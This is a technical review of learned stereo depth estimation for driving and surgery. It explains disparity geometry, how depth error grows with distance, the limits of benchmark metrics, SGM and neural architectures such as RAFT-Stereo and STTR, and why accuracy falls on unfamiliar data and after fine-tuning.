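# Reliability of learned stereo depth estimation in navigation and surgery when conditions differ from training

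## How two cameras measure distance, and what depends on the result

Stereo depth estimation measures distance with two ordinary cameras that sit side by side and take a picture at the same moment. A nearby object appears in noticeably different places in the two pictures, while a distant one hardly moves. A computer matches each point in the left picture with the same point in the right, then calculates distance from the shift between them. The geometry is simple, but researchers have worked on the matching for nearly half a century. According to *A Survey on Deep Stereo Matching in the Twenties* (Tosi, Bartolomei and Poggi, 2024), they used hand-designed algorithms for about twenty-five years before neural networks became the dominant approach in the late 2010s. A stereo network takes in the two images and outputs a shift for every pixel, which it learns to do from example pairs where the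 shifts are already known.

Training examples matter because the two images alone do not always determine the distance. *Stereopagnosia* (Wong, Mundhra and Soatto, 2020) lists the conditions under which they do: the surface is matte and smooth, the lighting is constant, both cameras can see the point, and the surface has enough texture to make the point distinctive. On a blank wall every candidate match looks equally good, and a point that only one camera can see has no match. In these cases the network fills in a value from what it learned about other scenes, which works well when the new scene resembles them. When it does not, whether a car or a surgical robot can rely on the result depends partly on the geometry of the stereo measurement.

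### The depth formula

The horizontal shift of a point between the left and right images, in pixels, is its disparity, *d*. The distance between the two cameras is the baseline, *B*. The formula that relates them to distance assumes two identical cameras pointing in exactly the same direction. However, no two cameras are identical, and lining them up on a common axis is very hard, according to a University of Zurich lecture on multiple-view geometry. Engineers therefore calibrate the pair by measuring each camera's focal length and lens distortion and the position of one camera relative to the other. They then warp both images into the form that an ideal pair would have produced, which is called rectification. After rectification, matching points lie on the same row, so a program needs to search only one row of the right image to match a left-image pixel.

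Now take a point that lies a distance *Z* ahead of the left camera and *X* to its right. Let *f* be the focal length in pixels, which is the distance from the centre of the lens to the sensor divided by the width of one pixel. By similar triangles, the point appears *fX*/*Z* pixels to the right of the centre of the left image. The right camera sits a distance *B* further to the right, so from there the point is only *X* − *B* to the side, and it appears at *f*(*X* − *B*)/*Z*. Subtracting the second position from the first gives

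d = fB / Z, and therefore Z = fB / d.

The formula holds whether or not a network does the matching. The camera maker Basler gives it in its product documentation, *General information on 3D data*, where *f* and *B* come from the calibration.

Calibration sets *f* and *B* once, and an error in either scales every distance by the same proportion. *MorphEyes* (2020), on a research quadrotor with an adjustable baseline, reports a maximum calibration error of 1.83 mm, about 0.7% of the baseline, which by the formula gives a distance error of about 7 mm per metre. A slight turn of one camera is more harmful because it adds a roughly constant amount to every disparity. At a focal length of 721 pixels, a turn of 0.08 degrees adds a whole pixel.

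### How the error grows with distance

Disparity is in the denominator, and this has an awkward consequence. Differentiating *Z* = *fB*/*d* with respect to *d* gives −*fB*/*d*², and replacing *d* by *fB*/*Z* turns the size of a small depth error into

depth error ≈ Z² × (disparity error) / (fB).

The depth error from a given matching mistake grows with the square of the distance, so it is four times as large for an object twice as far away.

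Geiger, Lenz and colleagues recorded KITTI, the most familiar driving dataset in this field, in and around Karlsruhe in 2011 (*Vision meets Robotics*). They used a Volkswagen station wagon with stereo cameras about 54 cm apart and recalibrated the cameras after every day's recording. *Pseudo-LiDAR++* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives 721 pixels and 0.54 m as typical values for the focal length and baseline of the rectified images. The product *fB* is then about 389 pixel-metres, so a car 50 m away has a disparity of 389/50, or about 7.8 pixels. If a network outputs 6.8 pixels, the formula puts the car at 57 m, and if it outputs 4.8, at 81 m. The table gives the same arithmetic for other distances.

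| True distance | True disparity | Computed distance if disparity is 1 px too small | Computed distance if disparity is 3 px too small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 77.9 px | 5.1 m | 5.2 m |
| 10 m | 38.9 px | 10.3 m | 10.8 m |
| 20 m | 19.5 px | 21.1 m | 23.6 m |
| 30 m | 13.0 px | 32.5 m | 39.0 m |
| 50 m | 7.8 px | 57 m | 81 m |
| 80 m | 4.9 px | 101 m | 209 m |

The first-order formula gives a depth error of 6.4 m for a one-pixel disparity error at 50 m. The exact error is 7.4 m if the disparity is too small and 5.7 m if it is too large. You et al. quote 5.8 m, close to the second case. The approximation is much less accurate when the disparity is three pixels too small, giving 19 m where the exact error is 31 m. The same disparity error therefore causes a larger depth error when it makes an obstacle look further away than when it makes it look nearer, and looking further away is the more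 dangerous mistake.

At this range, a matcher that could output only whole-pixel disparities would give coarse distances even if every match were correct. The whole disparities nearest to 7.8 pixels are 7 and 8, which correspond to 56 m and 49 m, so it could not report any distance between those two. Stereo systems therefore work in fractions of a pixel. Luxonis' *StereoDepth*, the documentation for that company's stereo cameras, describes a mode with eight steps per pixel. On KITTI's geometry, those steps would be about 0.8 m at 50 m, but they would not help if the match itself were wrong.

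The two lenses of an endoscope, the thin camera that a surgeon passes into the body, must fit side by side in a narrow tube, so the baseline is only a few millimetres. This example uses illustrative values of 1,000 pixels for *f* and 4.5 mm for *B*. Tissue 80 mm from the lens then has a disparity of about 56 pixels, and an error of one pixel changes the estimated depth by about 1.4 mm. If the disparity is three pixels too small, the tissue appears 4.5 mm deeper than it is. A one-pixel error changes the depth by under 2% here, compared with about 13% for the car at 50 m. But an error of 1.4 mm, which is negligible in driving, may be too large for a surgeon working next to an artery.

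A wider baseline would shrink the error in both settings, but according to the Zurich lecture it also raises the minimum distance the system can measure and makes matching harder close up. Many networks search only up to a fixed maximum disparity. You et al. consider disparities from 0 to 191 pixels, following an earlier network, and with KITTI's geometry that limit excludes everything nearer than about 2 m. This is tolerable on a road but can be a serious restriction in the body. *Deep Laparoscopic Stereo Matching with Transformers* (2022) describes a set of 19 endoscope test images whose disparities run up to 263 pixels. A network limited to 191 could not give the correct disparity for the nearest tissue in those images.

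### What the benchmark scores measure

Researchers usually score a stereo network by the error in its disparities. The end-point error (EPE) is the mean absolute difference between predicted and true disparity, in pixels. D1 is the share of pixels whose disparity error exceeds both 3 pixels and 5% of the true disparity. Both scores require a reliable, independent reference. KITTI's reference comes mainly from a laser scanner. For surgery, *SERV-CT* (2020) obtains reference depths from a CT scan that shows both the endoscope and the anatomy in front of it.

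D1 counts a prediction as wrong only if it fails both the 3-pixel test and the 5% test, so it tolerates large distance errors at long range. For the car at 50 m, 5% of the disparity is only 0.4 pixels, but a prediction that is 2.9 pixels too small, which puts the car at about 80 m, still counts as correct. Definitions of D1 differ on an error of exactly 3 pixels, which puts the car at 81 m. KITTI's *Scene Flow Evaluation 2015* accepts a pixel if the error is under 3 pixels or under 5%, so this prediction fails. Wong and colleagues require an error "greater than 3" for a failure, so it passes. On KITTI's geometry, the 3-pixel test is the looser of the two beyond about 6.5 m, a range that includes most of what matters on a road.

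Averaging over the image can also hide errors on distant objects. A car 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m tall, seen from 50 m away, covers roughly 26 by 22 pixels of a 1240 by 376 pixel KITTI image, or 0.12% of the picture. If a network is wrong by 3 pixels on the whole car and perfect everywhere else, and every pixel has a reference value, the EPE of that image is less than 0.004 pixels. That would be an excellent score on any leaderboard, and if the errors are just under 3 pixels, D1 is zero.

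As of 2026, the lowest D1 error rate over all pixels on KITTI's scene flow leaderboard is 1.37%. The same entry scores 1.12% on the background and 2.66% on foreground objects, so errors are more than twice as frequent on the objects a car might hit. These are excellent results on 200 test scenes, but they do not translate into a distance that a braking system could rely on.

The choice of score also affects what a network learns. You et al. argue that training a network to minimise disparity error puts too much weight on small depth errors nearby and too little on large ones far away, because a one-pixel error counts the same at any distance. They changed the network and its training objective to work on depth directly. On 3,769 KITTI validation images, this sharply reduced the typical error for distant points but slightly increased errors at very close range.

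Surgical papers tend to report more measures. *StereoMamba* (2025) reports EPE, the shares of pixels wrong by more than 2, 3 and 5 pixels, and the mean depth error in millimetres. *Robust Real-Time Endoscopic Stereo Matching under Fuzzy Tissue Boundaries* (2025) uses D1 with the same two thresholds as the driving benchmark. In the endoscope example above, D1 would count a 2.9-pixel error as correct even though it puts tissue more than 4 mm too deep. A mean error in millimetres is closer to what a surgeon needs to know, but a patch of bad depth over one blood vessel barely changes it.

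All of these figures also depend on the camera calibration. Both *StereoMamba* and *Robust Real-Time Endoscopic Stereo Matching under Fuzzy Tissue Boundaries* leave out two subsets of SCARED, a widely used collection of endoscope images of pig anatomy, because of calibration errors. *Recalibrating the KITTI Dataset Camera Setup for Improved Odometry Accuracy* (2021) cautions that the makers of KITTI, a driving dataset, supply images they have already rectified, so results on them depend on the default calibration.

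### From a wrong disparity to a wrong action

Stereo depth is safety-critical because other software, or a person, may act on it before anyone can check it. You et al. study a driving system that converts the network's disparities into a depth for each pixel, then converts the depths into a cloud of points in space. A detector draws a box around each cluster of points that looks like a vehicle or a pedestrian. They found that the detector reliably detected objects, but stereo placed entire objects too near or too far. In one example, the points clearly trace the shape of a car but are about 2 m away from it.

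A downstream planner is unlikely to detect such a mistake. Suppose a car travelling at 80 km/h towards a stationary vehicle can decelerate at 6 m/s², and its software starts to brake when the measured distance falls to 45 m. The car needs 41 m to stop, so with correct depth it stops just short of the vehicle. If every disparity on the vehicle is 3 pixels too small, the measured distance is 45 m when the true distance is 33 m, and the car hits the vehicle at about 35 km/h. Even if the disparities are only one pixel too small, the car hits it at about 11 km/h. A real design would add safeguards that this example omits, such as a second sensor or a comparison with earlier frames.

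An error in depth also makes the sideways position wrong, because the sideways position is calculated from depth. If the disparity is 3 pixels too small, a pedestrian 50 m ahead and 1.5 m to the right of the camera appears to be 81 m ahead and 2.4 m to the right. That could be enough to place the pedestrian outside the car's predicted path.

Understating distance causes different harm. If a network assigns a disparity of 10 pixels to a stretch of empty road, the planner receives a false report of an obstacle 39 m ahead, and the car may brake with traffic close behind. In surgery, overstating distance is again the dangerous error. In the endoscope example, a robot that moves an instrument towards tissue until the estimated distance reaches zero will press 1.4 mm too deep if the disparity is one pixel too small, and 4.5 mm too deep if it is three pixels too small.

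### Where stereo depth is in use, and who acts on it

*DISPBENCH* (Agnihotri, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) describes disparity estimation as crucial for surgery and autonomous navigation, and says it is often used in safety-critical real-world settings. These are kinds of use, not specific products, and the difference matters because a product with two cameras may not contain a stereo network. It may use hand-designed matching, which still works, or it may not need computed depth.

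Subaru's EyeSight, a driver-assistance system built around two forward-facing cameras, can apply the brakes itself, but the driver remains responsible for the car. Either a learned or a hand-designed algorithm can match the images from stereo cameras, so research on the failures of neural networks applies to EyeSight only to the extent that a network produces its depth estimates. The same is true of drones and warehouse robots. When these machines steer by stereo depth, however, their software usually carries out each manoeuvre with nobody ready to take over within a second.

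The hardware documentation doesn't settle the question either. Luxonis describes calibration, sub-pixel steps and filters that clean up the depth afterwards. Basler describes an optional projector that casts a random-looking pattern onto the scene, which gives the matcher texture on bare surfaces. These features can help both hand-designed and learned matchers.

Surgery differs most from the other uses because the surgeon perceives depth directly. The da Vinci robot, whose endoscope recorded the SCARED and SERV-CT datasets, shows the left image to the surgeon's left eye and the right image to the right eye. The surgeon moves the instruments with hand controls, so basic operation does not depend on a disparity map. Errors in computed depth become a hazard when the system uses it to display a measurement, to stop an instrument at a virtual boundary, or to carry out part of a task itself. The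 surgeon can still check a displayed measurement against what they see, but in the other two cases the software acts on the computed depth.

### Three ways for conditions to differ from training

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it processes in use, as when a network trained on computer-generated scenes is used on a real street. An image corruption is a degradation, such as sensor noise, blur, fog or compression, that is not designed to mislead the network. An adversarial input is an image change or physical object designed to make the network give a wrong answer.

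The categories overlap, since fog is also a distribution shift for a network that has seen only clear weather. Only the last category involves intent, which changes how one should test. Wong and colleagues found that random noise hardly affected the networks they examined, while changes of the same maximum size, computed for a particular network and image pair, caused large errors. A network can therefore pass a test with ordinary noise and still fail badly under a deliberate attack.

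## How a stereo network turns two images into disparities

Most stereo networks follow the same sequence of steps as the hand-designed programs that came before them. They describe each pixel, score how well it matches the candidates on the same row of the other image, clean up the scores using neighbouring pixels, and pick a disparity. Training sets most of the rules and constants that an engineer would choose in a hand-designed program.

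### Semi-global matching

Semi-global matching (SGM) is the classical method researchers most often compare with networks. Hirschmüller (2007), in *Stereo Processing by Semi-Global Matching and Mutual Information*, starts from a matching cost *C*(*p*, *d*) for every pixel *p* and candidate disparity *d*. The cost is low when pixel *p* in the left image resembles the pixel *d* places further left in the right image. The simplest cost is the difference in brightness. Hirschmüller preferred mutual information, a statistical measure that still works when the two cameras record the same surface at different brightnesses. The full array of costs is called a cost volume.

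A single pixel is weak evidence, because many pixels on a row may have the same grey value and noise can make a wrong match cheaper than the right one. SGM therefore penalises changes in disparity between neighbours. It looks for the disparity map *D* with the lowest value of

E(D) = Σₚ [ C(p, Dₚ) + P₁ × (neighbours that differ by 1 px) + P₂ × (neighbours that differ by more) ].

The small penalty P₁ allows for slanted and curved surfaces. P₂ is larger but does not grow with the size of the jump, so the map can still change abruptly at the edge of an object. Finding the exact minimum over a whole image would take far too long, so SGM works along straight lines that reach each pixel from 8 or 16 directions. If *q* is the previous pixel on a line, the cost at *p* is

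L(p, d) = C(p, d) + min{ L(q, d), L(q, d ± 1) + P₁, minᵢ L(q, i) + P₂ }.

The program adds up *L* over all the directions and takes the disparity with the lowest total.

Suppose P₂ is 8, and the line cost at *q* is 0 for a disparity of 20 pixels and very high for every other disparity. The next pixel is on the same wall, with a matching cost of 5 at 20 pixels and, by accident, 4 at 60 pixels. Its line costs are then 5 at 20 pixels and 4 + 8 = 12 at 60, so SGM favors 20 pixels. If the next pixel is instead on a post in front of the wall, its matching cost might be 30 at 20 pixels and 4 at 60. The line costs are then 30 and 12, so SGM accepts the jump to 60 pixels.

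SGM then fits a curve through the lowest cost and its two neighbours to estimate the disparity to a fraction of a pixel. It also computes a second disparity map from the right image and rejects pixels where the two maps disagree. An optional later step fills the resulting gaps by interpolation.

*Benchmarking stereo reconstruction for 3D printable Martian terrain models* (2026) still uses a version of this method as the classical baseline for images from the Curiosity rover, with 96 candidate disparities, comparison blocks of 7 pixels and several other settings chosen by hand.

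### Features and the cost volume

A network compares learned descriptions of the two images instead of raw brightness. It passes each image through layers of convolutions, small filters whose weights come from training. The output at each position is a feature vector, a list of numbers that summarises the pixel and its surroundings. Both images go through the same filters, so a point that looks similar in both should produce similar vectors.

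One way to build a cost volume from these vectors is correlation. Lipson, Teed and Deng (2021), in *RAFT-Stereo*, multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the products:

C(i, j, k) = Σₕ f(i, j, h) × g(i, k, h).

Here *f* and *g* are the features of the left and right images, *i* is the row, *j* and *k* are the columns in the left and right images, and *h* runs over the 256 entries of each vector. A large value indicates a good match at disparity *j* − *k*. The features are at a quarter or an eighth of the image's resolution. At a quarter, a disparity of 1 corresponds to 4 pixels in the original image.

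The other way is concatenation. *End-to-End Learning of Geometry and Context for Deep Stereo Regression* (Kendall, Martirosyan and colleagues, 2017) describes GC-Net, a network from the drone company Skydio. For each candidate disparity, GC-Net places the left vector and the shifted right vector side by side, and later layers learn how to compare them. Correlation reduces each comparison to a single number that measures how alike two patches are, which loses the information about what they show. Concatenation keeps that information, and Kendall and colleagues found that it gave better results than subtracting the features or using a distance measure. Their example is a car's windscreen, where the reflections are misleading but knowing that the surface belongs to a car helps.

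Storing the candidate matches takes a lot of memory. For a KITTI image, correlation at quarter resolution gives an array of 94 × 310 × 310, or about 9 million numbers. GC-Net works at half resolution and stores 64 numbers for each candidate, so with a maximum disparity of 192 pixels its array has about 716 million. Many networks fix a maximum disparity mainly to limit this memory use.

### Aggregation and the averaging problem

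As in SGM, a network's raw scores need refining because, on a patch of uniform sky, for example, every candidate disparity scores about the same. GC-Net refines them with three-dimensional convolutions over the cost volume's height, width and disparity. These convolutions serve the same purpose as SGM's penalties, but training determines how a score at one pixel influences those at neighbouring pixels. The network also shrinks the volume in stages, which brings in evidence from distant parts of the image.

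It then has to turn a column of costs into one disparity. Taking the candidate with the lowest cost would give only whole pixels, and it would also block training, which works by calculating how a small change in each weight alters the error. Kendall and colleagues replaced it with soft-argmin, which converts the costs *c* into probabilities and takes the mean:

d̂ = Σ d × p(d), where p(d) = exp(−c(d)) / Σₖ exp(−c(k)).

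The mean of the candidate disparities, weighted by probability, is accurate to a fraction of a pixel when the distribution has a single narrow peak. If there are two peaks, the mean can fall between them, at a disparity with little or no probability. Suppose a pixel lies on the edge of a near object, and the network assigns a probability of one half to a disparity of 8 pixels and one half to 40 pixels. The mean is 24 pixels. With KITTI's cameras, the two candidates correspond to a background at about 49 m and an object at about 10 m, but the mean corresponds to a depth of 16 m, where there is no surface.

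This matters even when the peaks are unequal. If the background has a probability of 0.9 and the near object 0.1, the mean is 11.2 pixels, and the estimated depth of the background falls from 49 m to 35 m. If the distribution for the sky were completely flat over 0 to 191 pixels, its mean would be 95.5 pixels, which would place the sky about 4 m in front of the car.

Kendall and colleagues acknowledged this weakness. They relied on the aggregation layers to leave one dominant peak, and on training to scale the costs so that the peak is sharp. Tosi and colleagues report that blurred edges are still a common fault of stereo networks. Blurred edges appear in a three-dimensional reconstruction as points floating between the object and the background.

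Networks without soft-argmin also predict disparities that fall in the empty space between two surfaces. The usual training objective, which is to minimise the absolute disparity error, helps to explain this. If pixels that look alike in the training data have a true disparity of 8 half the time and 40 half the time, the average error is 16 pixels for any answer from 8 to 40. The objective therefore penalises an answer between the two surfaces no more than an answer on either one. Later designs are meant to avoid the problem by averaging only around the highest peak, or by predicting separate disparities for the foreground and background and choosing one.

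### Iterative refinement

RAFT-Stereo adapts a network for optical flow, the task of tracking how each pixel moves between video frames. It estimates disparity by repeated correction, without three-dimensional convolutions.

The network starts with a disparity of zero everywhere. At each step, it looks up the correlation scores close to the current estimate, both in the full cost volume and in three coarser copies, each with half as many columns as the one before. The coarser copies cover a wider range of disparities, so a distant match can still influence the next step. A recurrent unit, a block of layers that carries a memory from one step to the next, combines these scores with the current disparity and features of the left image. It outputs a correction to the disparity, and the cycle repeats, typically 32 times. The memory exists at three resolutions, which helps information cross large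 blank areas. Finally, the network enlarges the disparity map to full size by taking learned weighted averages of neighbouring values.

Training scores every intermediate estimate, with later ones counting more:

L = Σᵢ 0.9^(N−i) × |d_true − dᵢ|.

Lipson and colleagues used 22 steps in training, which gives the first estimate about a ninth of the weight of the last. This makes it possible to stop early with a rougher estimate. A faster variant, which makes fewer of the slow high-resolution updates, cut the time for a KITTI image from 0.132 to 0.05 seconds. A car at 80 km/h travels 2.9 m in 0.132 seconds and 1.1 m in 0.05 seconds.

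The approach needs no preset maximum disparity. It has been very influential, and RAFT-Stereo and five networks derived from it take the top six places in the Middlebury ranking that Tosi and colleagues reproduce. However, each correction depends on local scores, which can be ambiguous. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Geometry Encoding Volume for Stereo Matching*, argue that raw correlations contain no wider information about the scene's geometry. They brought back a light version of the three-dimensional filtering, which also supplies a better starting estimate than zero. Other successors, which *MatchAttention* (2025) reviews, add depth cues from networks that work on a single image.

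### Matching by attention

In *Revisiting Stereo Depth Estimation From a Sequence-to-Sequence Perspective with Transformers*, Li, Liu and colleagues treat each pair of matching rows as two sequences, much as a translation program treats two sentences. Their network, STTR, uses attention, an operation that compares every item in a sequence with every other and mixes their features according to how well they match. STTR alternates between comparing pixels within a row and comparing them with the corresponding row of the other image. It also encodes the distance between pixels, so on a blank table top, where the features are otherwise almost identical, a pixel's features can reflect how far it is from the table's edge.

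STTR adds two rules that most other networks lack. The first is that a pixel in one image should match at most one pixel in the other, which STTR enforces softly by solving for all the matches on a row together. The second is that a pixel may have no match, in which case its probability goes to a separate "unmatched" option. To compute a disparity, STTR finds the most probable match and averages only over a window 3 pixels wide around it. In the example with peaks at 8 and 40 pixels, the result would therefore lie on one of the two surfaces. The window would contain only half of the probability, so STTR would also output a 50% probability that the pixel has no match.

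When STTR classifies a pixel as hidden from the other camera, it outputs a disparity of zero. Software that did not check the network's separate map of hidden pixels would convert that zero to an infinite distance.

The method has no built-in disparity limit. Li and colleagues trained one version only on disparities below 192 pixels, and it still correctly matched points with disparities as large as 458 pixels. The drawback is again memory. A straightforward implementation would need about 216 GB of memory to train on images of 960 by 540 pixels, so they recalculated intermediate results instead of storing them and compared only a sample of the positions.

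### How the learned methods compare with SGM

All three approaches use context to resolve ambiguous matches. SGM uses two penalties that apply to any scene, RAFT-Stereo uses a learned correction rule, and STTR uses learned comparisons along whole rows. STTR's rule of one match per pixel serves a similar purpose to SGM's comparison of the left and right disparity maps.

Early networks did better than SGM on some datasets and worse on others. The 2018 Robust Vision Challenge, which ranked methods across several datasets, included both SGM and PSMNet, a network similar to GC-Net. According to Tosi and colleagues' survey, PSMNet had a D1 of 2.3% on KITTI, against 6.4% for SGM. On the indoor scenes of Middlebury, 47% of PSMNet's pixels were wrong by more than 2 pixels, against 26% of SGM's. The winning network in the 2022 contest, a descendant of RAFT-Stereo, reduced these errors to 1.9% on KITTI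 and 9.5% on Middlebury, well below SGM's on both.

### What the images determine and what training supplies

Wong and colleagues write that "there is no need to learn stereo" where a scene meets their conditions for a reliable match, because two images are then enough to calculate its depth. Elsewhere, a method must use some assumption to fill in the disparity. The assumption can be general, such as SGM's assumption that surfaces tend to be smooth, or learned from other scenes.

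Matching fails in different ways under these conditions. On a blank wall, the network has to infer depth from the wall's edges and from walls in its training data. Glass is worse, because the images contain good evidence for the wrong surface. If a robot faces a glass door 2 m away with a textured wall behind it, 6 m from the robot, matching the wall correctly gives a depth of 6 m instead of 2 m. A mirror or polished floor causes a similar error because the reflected scene has its own disparity. To give the correct depth, the network must recognise the glass or reflective surface and override the match.

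Wherever one object stands in front of another, it hides part of the background from one camera. If the object has a disparity of 40 pixels and the background 8, the left image shows a 32-pixel strip of background along the object's left edge that the right camera cannot see. At the background's distance of 49 m, that strip is about 2.2 m across, wide enough to contain a pedestrian. The network would have to estimate that pedestrian's distance from the left image alone, using what it learned in training.

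Disparity is harder to estimate for pixels hidden from one camera than for pixels that both cameras can see. In Tosi and colleagues' Middlebury table, the best network's disparity is wrong by more than 2 pixels at 2.5% of the pixels visible to both cameras, and at 6.0% when hidden pixels are included.

The effect of glass and mirrors is larger still. Booster, an indoor dataset built around such materials, divides surfaces into four classes, from ordinary opaque ones to the most transparent or reflective. RAFT-Stereo's disparities were wrong by more than 2 pixels at 28% of pixels in the first class and 80% in the last. Fine-tuning, which is further training on data from the intended setting, reduced the share of wrong pixels in the last class to 65% and the average error there from 49 pixels to 12. The test images were the same, so the improvement came from what the network had learned about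 these materials. The share of wrong pixels on ordinary surfaces rose slightly, to 31%.

The network processes textured and blank areas with the same filters, and most networks output a disparity for both without indicating which kind of area it came from. Even good texture does not guarantee that the match determines the output, since Wong and colleagues could alter disparities on textured surfaces with small, specially computed changes to the images.

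### Training and test data

What a network learns about walls, glass and hidden areas depends on its training data. Measuring true depth for every pixel of a real scene is slow and expensive, so training usually begins with computer-generated images, for which the rendering program can compute the exact disparity. The standard collection is Scene Flow, whose largest part, FlyingThings3D, shows random objects floating through space. Datasets of real scenes are much smaller.

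| Dataset | Content | Size | Source of true depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene Flow | Computer-generated: floating objects, an animated film and street scenes | About 35,000 training and 4,400 test pairs | Rendering program |
| KITTI 2012 and 2015 | Roads in and around Karlsruhe | 194 and 200 training pairs | Mainly a laser scanner on the car |
| Middlebury | High-resolution indoor scenes | 23 pairs for training or validation, 15 for testing | Projected light patterns |
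| ETH3D | Greyscale indoor and outdoor scenes | 27 training and 20 test pairs | Laser scanner |
| Booster | Indoor scenes with glass, mirrors and shiny objects | 419 pairs from 64 scenes | Projected patterns, after the makers coated the difficult surfaces |

The laser scanner used for KITTI provides true disparities for only some of the pixels in each image, so networks get no training signal from the rest. Scene Flow provides true disparities even for points that one camera cannot see. A network trained on both datasets therefore learns much of how to fill in hidden areas from scenes that do not look like streets.

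Lipson and colleagues trained RAFT-Stereo in the usual sequence of pretraining and then fine-tuning. They pretrained it for 200,000 steps on Scene Flow, varying the colours, stretching the images and slightly misaligning the right image to imitate imperfect rectification. For the KITTI leaderboard, they fine-tuned it for another 5,000 steps on KITTI's training images. For Middlebury, they fine-tuned it for 4,000 steps on the 23 available pairs.

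They considered ETH3D too small for training, so they fine-tuned the network on Scene Flow images converted to greyscale, with the brightness altered to resemble ETH3D's often overexposed pictures. The network ranked first among published methods, with disparity errors of more than 1 pixel at 2.4% of pixels. This counts as a zero-shot result because the network trained on no ETH3D images, but its developers knew what those images looked like and prepared it for them. A vehicle or robot may meet conditions that nobody has anticipated.

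Small test sets also make the rankings less conclusive. KITTI 2015 has 200 test images and Middlebury has 15. Li and colleagues note that competing networks often differ by less than one percentage point after fine-tuning, and conclude that they cannot tell whether the differences between the networks they compared are significant. KITTI also evaluates only disparities below 192 pixels, so its scores don't measure accuracy on the nearest obstacles.

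## Why accuracy falls on unfamiliar scenes, and how far larger training sets help

The networks with the lowest error rates on the KITTI leaderboard were fine-tuned on KITTI, and they can do far worse with another camera in another place. Newer designs have narrowed this gap, and Jing, Luo and colleagues (2025) write in *Lite Any Stereo* that progress with deep learning has led many researchers to regard stereo vision as largely solved. Whether they are right depends on what causes the errors in unfamiliar scenes, because more training images help with only some causes.

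### Appearance, geometry and range

Changes in lighting, surfaces or the camera's sensor alter how a scene looks, which harms the feature stage first. Training makes the filters produce similar vectors for matching patches, but only for the kinds of patch in the training images. If the filters respond to something that differs between the two real cameras, such as exposure, the true match may no longer score highest, and every later stage starts from misleading scores. The aggregation stage can also fail because it has learned which surfaces tend to be smooth and continuous, so a network trained on many walls and few hedges may reconstruct a hedge as a flat surface.

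A change of camera alters the disparities even if the scene looks the same. With KITTI's cameras, a car 20 m away has a disparity of 19.5 pixels. Suppose a mobile robot has a focal length of 700 pixels and a baseline of 12 cm. The same car then has a disparity of 4.2 pixels. The matching scores should still peak in the right place, since the similarity of two patches does not depend on the baseline. The trouble comes where matching is weak and the aggregation and refinement stages rely on context. An object of width *W* at distance *Z* is *fW*/*Z* pixels wide in the image and has a disparity of *fB*/*Z*, so

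disparity / width in the image = B / W.

Distance and focal length cancel out of the ratio of a vehicle's disparity to its width in pixels, leaving the camera baseline divided by the vehicle's true width. In images from KITTI's car, this ratio is 0.3 for any vehicle 1.8 m wide, and a network could learn to use it instead of matching the two images. On the robot, the correct ratio is 0.067. If the network used 0.3 for a dark, featureless van, it would estimate a disparity 4.5 times the correct value and place the van at less than a quarter of its true distance. Training on cameras with many different baselines prevents the ratio from being constant, which is one reason to mix datasets.

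A network that averages over a fixed set of candidate disparities in its cost volume cannot output a value above the largest candidate. More training data does not change this unless the designers also enlarge the cost volume. With the same disparity limit, doubling the resolution of KITTI's images would double the focal length in pixels and raise the nearest measurable distance from about 2 m to 4 m. Liu, He and Gong (2026) acknowledge in *WAVE-Stereo* that their network's limit of 192 pixels is often too small for close-range scenes with a wide baseline and high resolution. Some networks allow a higher limit at test time, and for these Wen, Dewan and Birchfield (2025), in *Fast-FoundationStereo*, set it to 416 pixels on half-size Middlebury images. RAFT-Stereo has no fixed limit, but its refinement stage may still have to make larger corrections than it made in training.

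### Shortcuts in computer-generated images

Early networks trained only on computer-generated images often did badly on real ones. Chuah, Tennakoon and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Domain Robustness in Stereo Matching Networks by Removing Shortcut Learning*, attributed this mainly to shortcuts, which are rules that work on data like the training set and fail elsewhere. In a rendered pair, the two views of a point usually have almost the same colour, so a network can find many matches by comparing colours, without learning anything about shape. Two real cameras record slightly different colours, and the measured differences were larger in KITTI and Middlebury than in the rendered datasets. Rendered surfaces are also too simple. A rendered car door, for example, may lack the reflections that make a real one hard to match.

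Some of the evidence for the colour shortcut comes from rendered images. An ordinary network failed on the kind of rendered scene it had trained on when the colours were changed slightly, so the unfamiliar look of real streets could not be the whole explanation.

Chuah and colleagues altered the training images to remove the shortcuts. They changed the brightness, contrast and saturation of the left and right images by different amounts, with brightness factors from 0.4 to 2. In one of the two images, they also changed the colour of two to four patches, each 50 to 100 pixels on a side, and added grain to them. They then trained PSMNet and a similar network, GwcNet, on Scene Flow and on SYNTHIA, a collection of rendered street scenes, and tested both on real images without fine-tuning.

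PSMNet's error rate on KITTI 2015 fell from 28.0% to 4.0%. The colour changes alone reduced it to 4.5%, and the patches alone to 8.1%. GwcNet's error rate fell from 11.3% to 3.8%. On half-size Middlebury images, counting errors above 2 pixels, PSMNet went from 33.9% to 10.4% and GwcNet from 25.5% to 9.1%. In a separate comparison that used only Scene Flow for training, PSMNet had an error rate of 30.7% on KITTI without the changes and 4.3% with them, compared with 7.6% for SGM, which needs no training.

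The size of the improvement does not prove that shortcuts were the whole cause, because random brightness changes also add variety. Chuah and colleagues note that these changes imitate different times of day. Even so, the same researchers and one more colleague followed up in 2022 with ITSA, a training method meant to avoid shortcuts automatically, and WAVE-Stereo's training in 2026 still includes separate colour changes for the two images.

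### What fine-tuning gains and loses

*Robust Synthetic-to-Real Transfer for Stereo Matching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, CVPR 2024) showed that fine-tuning a network on images from the intended setting, which seems the obvious way to close any remaining gap, can make it less accurate on other datasets. The team started with IGEV-Stereo (Xu and colleagues), which adds light three-dimensional filtering to RAFT-Stereo's approach, using weights trained on Scene Flow. They fine-tuned it on either KITTI or Booster, an indoor set with glass and mirrors, and tested each version on all the datasets. The table gives the percentage of pixels whose error exceeds 3 pixels on KITTI, 2 on Middlebury and Booster, and 1 on ETH3D. DKT is the team's proposed remedy for the loss of accuracy. The starting values differ slightly between the two experiments, presumably because each set aside different test images.

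| Training | KITTI 2015 | Middlebury | ETH3D | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene Flow only (KITTI experiment) | 5.4 | 7.1 | 3.6 | 17.6 |
| Then fine-tuned on KITTI | 1.4 | 12.2 | 23.9 | 18.4 |
| Then fine-tuned on KITTI with DKT | 1.4 | 7.1 | 3.6 | 15.5 |
| Scene Flow only (Booster experiment) | 6.0 | 7.1 | 3.6 | 19.5 |
| Then fine-tuned on Booster | 55.4 | 19.8 | 93.3 | 12.9 |
| Then fine-tuned on Booster with DKT | 4.7 | 6.6 | 2.6 | 12.6 |

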